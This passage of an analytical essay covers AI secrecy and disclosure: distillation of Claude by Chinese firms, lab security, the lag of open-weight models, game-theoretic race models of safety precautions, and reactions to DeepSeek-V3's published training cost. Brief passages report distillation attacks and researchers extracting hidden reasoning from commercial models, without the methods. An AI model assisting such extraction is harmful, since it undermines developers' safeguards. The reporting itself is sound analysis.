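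It is harder to say how much distillation helps. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that well-run companies would hardly invest so much in distillation if it brought little benefit. That is reasonable, but a company might also do it to save money while gaining only a few weeks. The report also cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares them with the 6.4 billion tokens of selected examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. It says that even a third of the total would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude". But the three companies' shares were very unequal. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek obtained roughly 1.4 to 4 billion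 tokens, less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

CNAS acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can directly measure the gain from distillation. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be due to distillation or to Chinese companies concentrating on skills they can sell.

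Better defences might eventually show whether Chinese progress depends heavily on Claude, because that progress should slow if it does. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. But anonymous sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that no public technical evidence confirms this. If the claim is true, one company's defences do little to protect the American lead as long as another's are weaker.

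### Theft and the security of laboratories

CNAS lists industrial espionage among the ways China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power, but nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek stole OpenAI's method. In the best-known prosecution, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Such files would help a rival build a training cluster, but they are a different kind of secret from o1's training method. Court cases are also a poor guide to how often theft happens, because some thefts may never be detected.

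A method is harder to guard than a model's weights. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights would occupy 671 gigabytes, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size. An employee can remember the central formula of R1's training, which fits on one line. American developers have invested heavily in protecting weights, according to CNAS, but those measures won't necessarily protect an idea that hundreds of people need for their work. A state intelligence service also has more patience than a competitor and can recruit insiders, as the Soviet Union did during the wartime atomic bomb project.

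Most public statements about laboratory security come from the laboratories themselves, but in July 2026 independent researchers tried to recover hidden reasoning from the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Tom's Hardware, they succeeded, reported the weakness to the companies and could not repeat the attack afterwards. Hidden reasoning was therefore less secure than customers might have assumed, and outside scrutiny led to repairs. The tests did not measure how well the companies could withstand an insider or a government's hackers, which matters most for keeping a training method secret.

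### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. About the same time passed between the releases of o1-preview and R1, so the wider gap that Patel and colleagues expected has not appeared on this measure.

The lag in cyber tasks may be somewhat longer. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and on longer exercises about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a lag of six to seven months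 in October for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, matched neither. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The lag measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level, so it doesn't show how long the follower will take to reach theirs.

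The lag of open-weight models is also not the same as the lag of Chinese models. The figures compare only models that outsiders can test. A Chinese company could have a stronger model that it hasn't released, as American companies often do, and a government may have access to unreleased models.

These figures don't measure what the lag would have been without secrecy. Chinese companies could be four months behind only because they have fewer advanced chips, or they could be two months behind if American developers published their methods, with secrecy adding the other two. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* identifies GLM-5.3 as the model that Z.ai was developing when it tried to distil Claude. If Anthropic is right, part of the measured lag also reflects how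 well American companies protected access to their models, regardless of what they published about training.

### Whether algorithmic insights are worth guarding

Those who regard algorithmic insights as a national-security asset start from the American controls on chip exports, which limit how much compute Chinese companies can use. A better algorithm gives more capability for the same compute, and customs officers can't stop it at a border. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, obtaining a year's worth of rivals' insights helps a company as much as quadrupling its supply of chips. Publishing the insights would therefore undo part of what the export controls achieve. There are also military stakes. According to CNAS, a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has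 worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek's models.

The usual reply is the general argument for disclosure, that secrecy hinders overseers more than rivals. If security is weak, a rival state can steal an unpublished method while the public stays uninformed. This is persuasive about the most capable states, but secrecy still has some use. Most companies and governments don't have first-rate intelligence services, and even a capable service has to know what to look for. R1 also suggests that better security may not keep a method from rivals for long, since several developers reached o1's level within months and no known theft explains it.

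A hypothetical calculation helps to separate the two disputes, about how long a secret would last and how likely it is to be kept:

expected lead from secrecy = months of lead if the secret holds × chance that it holds

Suppose rivals would need six months to rediscover a method that they would have at once if the developer published it. Suppose also a 90% chance that no departing employee takes it to a rival, an 80% chance that no rival gains the same ability by distillation, and a 50% chance that no insider or intruder steals it. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, and the expected lead is about 2.2 months. Raising the chance of preventing theft from 50% to 90% increases the expected lead to 3.9 months. But if rivals could rediscover the method in two months, the expected lead would be only 1.3 months even with the better security.

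The formula understates the expected lead because it treats a secret that leaks as worthless. If leaks came after two months on average, the expected lead in the first example would be 3.4 months instead of 2.2. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The examples still show why security matters most for methods that rivals would be slow to find on their own.

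The public loses just as much from secrecy when the secret leaks. In the first example, a rival catches up early in 64% of cases, through a departing employee, theft or distillation. But researchers and regulators who depend on publication go without the method in every case.

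## What rivals' knowledge of each other does to safety in a race

A rival that learns only how much compute OpenAI used can't copy OpenAI's method, but it can better judge how far behind it is, and it may hurry as a result. Researchers have built two closely related models of this response to study whether competitors behave more safely when they can see each other's position. In both models, competitors can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

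### Why ignorance can be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

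Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take risks with safety and strong teams can be careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.3, because any more would let the runner-up overtake it by cutting precautions.

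For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own, and zero when teams don't know even their own. Public information is dangerous here because close rivals can see that they are close. Private information leads to great risks only when every team is weak, which happens less often. But Armstrong and colleagues found that private information can be more dangerous than public when enmity and μ are both low. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is about 42% with public information and 56% with private.

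### A race that luck can decide

In that model the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. They consider two states, i and j, competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology:

performance of i: k_i = x_i − s_i

chance that i wins = e^(m·k_i) ÷ (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

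payoff to i = s_i × (chance that i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × (chance that j wins)

A state's research capability, x, is fixed during the race, but the state chooses its level of safety, s. As before, s is between 0 and 1 and is also the probability that the state avoids disaster if it wins. Performance, k, is the capability that remains after the state gives some up for safety, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

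Decisiveness, m, measures how strongly a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. When m is zero, chance alone decides the winner. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

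Enmity, η, is how bad it is for a state to lose to its rival. It can be high because the two states are already bitter rivals, as in the wartime fear of a German bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it can also be high because the technology is powerful enough to endanger whoever lacks it.

### A close pair and a distant pair

In this example, enmity is 0.9, and the two states are either equally capable or differ in capability by 1. The value of m is 2 in a race with a lot of luck and 10 in a race with little. Both states start with complete safety, and then one of them, the weaker if they differ, gives up 0.2 of it. This raises its performance by 0.2, and the formula gives its new chance of winning. The last two columns of the table show where the states end up when both choose freely.

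| Rivals | m | Chance of winning, before and after the cut | Safety in equilibrium | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 50% → 60% | 1 for both | 0% |
| Equal | 10 | 50% → 88% | 0.22 for both | 78% |
| Gap of 1 | 2 | 12% → 17% | leader 1, laggard 0.72 | 5% |
| Gap of 1 | 10 | 0.005% → 0.03% | leader 0.99, laggard 0.21 | 9% |

The equilibrium follows from the payoff. A little more safety makes a victory more likely to end well but also makes victory less likely. Unless a state is already at one of the limits, it stops adding safety when

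m × (rival's chance of winning) × (s_i − (1 − η)s_j) = 1

Equal rivals each win half the time and choose the same level of safety, so the condition reduces to s = 2 ÷ (mη). When m = 10, s is 0.22. When m = 2, the formula gives 1.11, which is above the maximum, so both states choose complete safety.

When decisiveness is high, how much safety rivals keep depends heavily on the gap between them. Equal rivals drop most of their precautions because if one didn't, the other could win with a small cut. A leader that knows it is far ahead can keep almost all of its precautions and still win about 90% of the time. Public information therefore leads close rivals to cut precautions but lets distant rivals keep them. When decisiveness is low, even equal rivals keep their precautions because cutting them gains so little.

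But at m = 10, the distant laggard still gives up most of its safety. Its first cut multiplies a tiny chance of winning about sevenfold, and it has little to lose, since the leader's success is worth only 0.1 to it. Nearly all of the 9% risk comes from the races the laggard wins. On Emery-Xu and colleagues' own formula, a laggard's safety never exceeds 1 − η as m grows without limit, although they write that states far apart "compete less". This low safety does no harm in that limit because the laggard can't win and the model assumes that a losing state causes no disasters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's technology cause disasters too, risk rose in all the information conditions they studied.

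When rivals are less hostile to each other, the one that is behind is more willing to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial rival uses the technology only after catching up.

Experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind is weak. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. Each round, a safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half, at the risk of a setback for the winner. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after their preregistered predictions had failed. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only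 one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players could always see each other's moves, so the experiment did not compare public information with private.

### When public information is safer

A state that knows only its own capability has to choose the same level of safety whichever rival it faces. If it is weak, it takes risks without knowing whether it would lose despite them or win without them. Public information removes that uncertainty. Its overall effect on safety depends on how often rivals turn out to be close in capability and how sharply they react when they are.

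Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness (m) is high. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information becomes the riskier of the two when m rises above 6. As m falls, close rivals who can see each other restore their precautions quickly, as the equal pair in the example does between m = 10 and m = 2. Weak states respond more slowly if they can't see their rivals. As m approaches zero, every state chooses complete safety whatever it knows.

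The switch at 6 depends on enmity and on how widely capabilities vary, so it is not a general threshold. Even where public information is riskier, the difference may be small. With the simulation's values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for unlimited decisiveness give a chance of disaster of about 49.5% with either kind of information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their result with four episodes. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States, a close second, gave new priority to its delayed satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have chosen not to race. Finally, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The episodes fit the model but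 do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile race is as much evidence about false claims as about silence, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise favouring public knowledge of capabilities early in research or in novel fields, and private knowledge in the final stages or in well-established fields. Bostrom reached a similar view about the timing of openness through a different argument.

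### How well the model fits AI

Training compute is only a rough sign of capability. Because methods improve, a run much smaller than last year's leading run could produce an equally good model. A published figure can therefore make a rival look closer or further away than it is, as DeepSeek-V3's training cost may have done. The models of the race compare only two cases, full knowledge of a rival's capability and none. AI developers are already somewhere between the two, because they can test each other's released models. Publishing compute would add a little to that knowledge, so its effect on the race, good or bad, is probably much smaller than the difference between those cases.

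Companies also differ from states because a government can require every company under its authority to take the same precautions, which removes the advantage of cutting them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond the borders of a single state. Losing may also harm a company less than a state, because several AI companies can sell similar products at once. Enmity between companies could therefore be well below 0.9, although investors who expect a single winner would push it up.

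Companies can also react to each other over time, whereas in both models each competitor chooses its safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

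A strong objection to the argument for keeping rivals ignorant is that over many rounds, competitors can use information to check that the other is holding back, whereas in a single round it can only show them where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. However, the information that would make restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model is about the capabilities of undeployed systems, so publishing the compute used for an old model would do little to help.

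More than two developers compete at the frontier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, a two-player model of a race between the United States and China, concedes that private companies and smaller states may be players too. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas allow any number of teams. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% under public information and from 33% to 67% under private information. In this case, the number of rivals matters far more than what they know about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

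The most important omission from both models is that disclosure can improve a rival's own capability, not just its knowledge of the leader's. If the distant laggard in the example obtained the leader's training method and drew level, the chance of disaster would rise from 9% to 78% at m = 10 but fall from 5% to zero at m = 2. Publishing a method could therefore change the race much more than publishing the size of a training run, and in a decisive race it would make disaster more likely.

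### What would show that AI development is highly decisive

Decisiveness is measurable in principle. Rearranging the formula for the chance of winning gives

m = ln(chance that i wins ÷ chance that j wins) ÷ (k_i − k_j)

A researcher could list many past contests to reach a particular ability, record each developer's compute, staff and results before the contest, and see who got there first. m would be high if developers with slightly better resources nearly always won, and low if weaker ones often won.

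The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands often since GPT-4 lost it. This could be due to luck, or to a highly decisive race in which companies overtook each other whenever one finished a larger training run. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing the compute and dates of each run, which developers now withhold. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how decisive the race is, so they can't tell whether letting rivals see each other's position makes it safer.

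Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss, which suggests that extra compute brings reliable gains and that decisiveness is high, at least for scaling up a known method. But the disappointing attempts at reasoning models before o1 look more like a search for an idea that works, and decisiveness is low in that kind of search.

What a developer wins by coming first also matters. DeepSeek approached the level of OpenAI's o1 within months, so OpenAI's lead was not decisive. A lead of a few weeks would be much more decisive if it let a company automate its research and pull away from everyone else. A gap that kept widening after a new ability appeared, even though rivals had similar chips and staff, would be evidence of this.

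Developers could also report how many weeks each safety test delays a release, which would show how much speed they gain by skipping it. The models assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit, but OpenAI spent months on safety work for GPT-4 without losing first place.

Finally, competitors act on their beliefs about decisiveness, whether or not those beliefs are right. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain competitors are that progress will be rapid. Internal forecasts and launch decisions would be better evidence of this than public statements, since a company seeking investment has reason to sound certain.

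## DeepSeek-V3's published training cost and the reaction to it

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. A month later, investors and politicians were treating the figure as evidence that a Chinese company could match leading American models for a tiny fraction of the money. The most secretive developers publish no such figures, so the episode is a rare chance to see how markets and governments react to one.

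### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and the later stages of training took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

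2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The price is hypothetical, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. Epoch AI prices such chips at $1.50 to $3 an hour each, and at those rates the same training run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

The two formulas for training compute allow a check on the hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

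6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This comes to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip over the pre-training hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the H800's peak at 1,500 trillion at the low precision DeepSeek used, so utilisation was about 23%. That is unremarkable, though below the 30 to 50% that Epoch expects of large runs. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice the hours it reported, its utilisation would have been oddly low, at about 11%.

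Some people doubted the compute figure because Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and performs much worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to improvements in V3's architecture that Llama lacks. In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, the physicist William Press (2025) calculated a similar total of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU-hours, from the model's dimensions and a rule of thumb that developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. He estimated a cost of only $2.9 million because he assumed cheaper chips.

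Neither check can prove how much text DeepSeek used, which only the company knows. But anyone can confirm the model's size from its weights, and the reported GPU-hours fit that size. Later disclosures make V3 look less exceptional. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 1.4 million, or $2.75 million, for the much smaller Olmo 3.1.

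### What it leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which test what a component of a model contributes by changing or removing it. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Patel and colleagues compared quoting the figure as the cost of V3 to quoting one line from a product's bill of materials. A team had spent several months developing one of the innovations behind V3's efficiency, a way of reducing the memory a model needs while it answers.

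Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They were confident that the company had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. These estimates don't contradict the technical report's $5.6 million, which covers only the use of 2,048 chips for about two months. Patel and colleagues counted roughly 50,000 chips, which DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

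The most useful missing number is the computing cost of the research that led to V3. DeepSeek has not published it, but Denain and Wu (2026), writing for Epoch AI, estimated the equivalent for three other companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. Final runs were 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI's 2024 spending was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion.

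If V3's final run made up a similar share of the research behind it, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This range is only an illustration, because the three percentages describe a year of spending on several models and have wide margins of error. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and without the family of video models it belongs to, the company's share would fall to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of the computation is probably higher.

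Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes to exploration, a competitor that learns what works can reproduce the result for much less. We would then expect a follower to spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. This matters to a developer deciding what to publish, because rivals could learn little about avoiding failed experiments from the price of V3's final run, but a good deal from the 2024 report's long account of V3's architecture and training.

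DeepSeek published a second cost figure in September 2025, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* in the journal Nature. Turning V3's base model into R1 had taken 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero, an earlier experimental reasoning model, accounted for $202,000 of this, R1 itself for $82,000, and the preparation of training examples for $10,000. These figures exclude trials with a smaller model on older A100 chips. Adding V3's training run brings the published total to about $5.9 million.

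The figure DeepSeek eventually published for R1 weakens Patel and colleagues' suspicion that the company had first left out R1's compute to hide a larger stock of chips. The training runs it described used 512 H800s, a quarter of the number in the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek may have used many more chips in work it left out, but the published figure is not evidence that it did.

### From a technical report to a market fall

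DeepSeek-V3's training cost was public about a month before the market reacted to it. On 26 December 2024, Willison called it by far the most interesting detail in the report, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 without a cost figure, and its app became the most popular free download on Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Its shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss.

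By then people had attached the December figure to the January model. Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million, though he noted that this left out research and experiments. The opposite mistake followed in September, when the subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of making R1 as $300,000. The article itself explained that DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on the base model.

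PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recounts that by 28 January Bank of America had called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because of what it omitted. The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and argued that V3 was roughly in line with the steady fall in costs. He also revealed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which Anthropic had kept private until DeepSeek's figure made secrecy awkward. Willison remarked that he had not seen the Sonnet figure anywhere before.

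### What a later Chinese release adds

The market fall alone is hard to interpret because investors learned several things about DeepSeek at once. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares it with the reaction to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Both models came close to the best American ones, but only R1 was cheap. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot charged $15 for K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less than with Sol. Moonshot also did not claim unusually cheap training when it released K3.

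Taboga measures each change from the closing price on the first day of a window to the closing price on the last.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
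| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 the largest losses were among companies that make chips and equip data centres. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing power AI requires. If a company could train and serve a leading model for far less than analysts had assumed, the forecasts of chip sales were too high. K3 gave investors no such reason to revise them. It was another good model at about the market price, so it mainly threatened other companies selling similar models, and two of its Chinese competitors had the largest losses in the table.

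Taboga does not present the returns as estimates of what either release caused. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing semiconductor shares while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Other news could have deepened the falls or masked part of them, so the returns are not upper limits on the effect either. He also admits that his choice of dates is somewhat arbitrary. The January window covers one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's, and the July window covers two. MiniMax and Zhipu were not publicly traded in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt their shares as K3 did.

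Nvidia's much larger fall in January 2025 still supports Taboga's reading. Meta's small gain fits too, since Meta buys enormous numbers of chips and would benefit from needing fewer. But R1's low price to customers could have produced the same pattern even if no training cost had been published. RAND, an American policy institute, mentions both the training cost and the price in explaining the fall. The comparison with K3 is between a cheap model and an expensive one, so it can't separate the effect of the training cost from that of the price of use.

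### The political response

On the day of the fall, President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". According to Mok, he also saw it as positive because companies might get the same results without "spending billions and billions". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the race would be. Sacks added that it vindicated Trump's decision to rescind President Biden's AI safety rules, which he believed had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer notes that China had in fact adopted extensive safety regulations.

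Sacks took the news as a reason for fewer precautions, which resembles how rivals in the race models respond when they discover that they are close. But Trump had revoked Biden's order days before the market fell, so DeepSeek gave the administration a new justification for a decision it had already made.

The dispute over export controls was more evenly matched, and both sides relied on the same $5.6 million figure. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that, if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to invent efficient methods, so the controls may have been speeding up the progress they aimed to slow. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued instead that V3 showed the controls had been late and badly designed. DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls began and trained V3 on H800s, which matched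 the H100's computing performance and which the US government did not ban until October 2023. RAND added that American companies also pursue efficiency, and that a company short of chips can run fewer of the experiments that produce it.

The best evidence for RAND's side comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. He said this in 2024, before DeepSeek drew much attention outside the field, though a founder who wants more chips has an interest in saying it.

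The published cost could not settle the argument over export controls. Controls would struggle to prevent a final training run on only 2,048 chips. They should do more to hinder the hundreds of experiments that precede such a run, but DeepSeek's published figure excludes those. Doubts about its hardware also persisted. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that American officials claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in the supplement to its Nature paper.

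Spending on AI chips kept growing despite investors' fears on 27 January. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Use of the models grew even faster. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, increased from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from the four leading American developers lost much of their share of this traffic, but their volume still grew almost fortyfold. Taboga sees this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it.

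### Did the figure fuel a race, correct an error or mislead?

Someone who favours withholding training details could argue that the disclosure fuelled a race between China and the United States. Within a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its surprisingly low training cost, the American president told his country's industries to compete harder. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James expected more federal money for AI research and infrastructure as a result.

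The sequence of events only weakly supports this reading. The White House had announced Stargate, a privately funded plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres, days before the market fell, and chip sales had been rising for years. R1's abilities and price would have alarmed US officials even if nobody had known what V3 cost. It is also unclear whether a low cost figure should lead rivals to spend more or less, since Trump hoped it would let companies spend less. The figure might matter more to companies and governments that had assumed they could not afford to compete. Showing that it intensified the race would require budgets from before and after 27 January, and internal documents that attribute any increase to V3's cost rather than R1's quality.

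Another possibility is that the disclosure corrected a false belief about costs that had persisted because American labs kept theirs secret. Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation well. If people had known that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took tens of millions of dollars to train, a Chinese model trained for $5.6 million would have looked like a clear improvement rather than a miracle.

RAND estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Over the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, that implies a sixfold reduction. Epoch's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is also about six times V3's. On these numbers, V3 was close to the trend, or somewhat ahead of it, since it matched newer models than the original GPT-4. But the estimate for GPT-4 has a very wide margin of error, so nobody outside OpenAI could have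 made the comparison with confidence in January 2025.

Investors' new belief was not obviously more accurate than their old one, which weakens this reading. Those who sold Nvidia because they expected AI to need fewer chips were wrong about the following 18 months. Some of them may have been right that final training runs cost less than they had thought, but still drawn the wrong conclusion, because most chips are used for other work.

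The evidence best fits a third reading, that people misinterpreted a true but narrow figure because they had no comparable figures. DeepSeek had stated the exclusions plainly, but people compared the cost of one run with American companies' entire budgets. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 900 times V3's published cost on research compute, but only about 90 times that cost on its final runs, which produced several models. Even interested people had little information. One reader, commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, could not understand why investors expected such vast revenues for Nvidia if a near-frontier model cost only $10 million to $100 million to train. Denain and Wu's breakdown of research spending would have partly answered this, but it appeared a year later and relied on documents that two companies had to publish to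 sell shares.

DeepSeek bears some of the responsibility. Mok found no substantive evidence against the company's figures, but thought it had counted costs in a way that made V3 look as cheap as possible. A developer that chooses which costs to publish can mislead readers without stating anything false, and readers can't notice this if its rivals publish nothing to compare.

One good comparison did exist, which counts against this reading. In July 2024, Meta had reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, about 11 times V3's total. At $2 an hour, that is $62 million. Yet Mercer and colleagues repeated a claim that V3 had cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, and Stanford's AI Index put Llama's cost at $170 million, which is 30 times V3's. These ratios differ largely because of different ways of pricing a GPU-hour. Comparing compute would have been safer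 than comparing dollars. Epoch's compute figures for the two models give a ratio of about 11 or 12, close to the ratio of GPU-hours.

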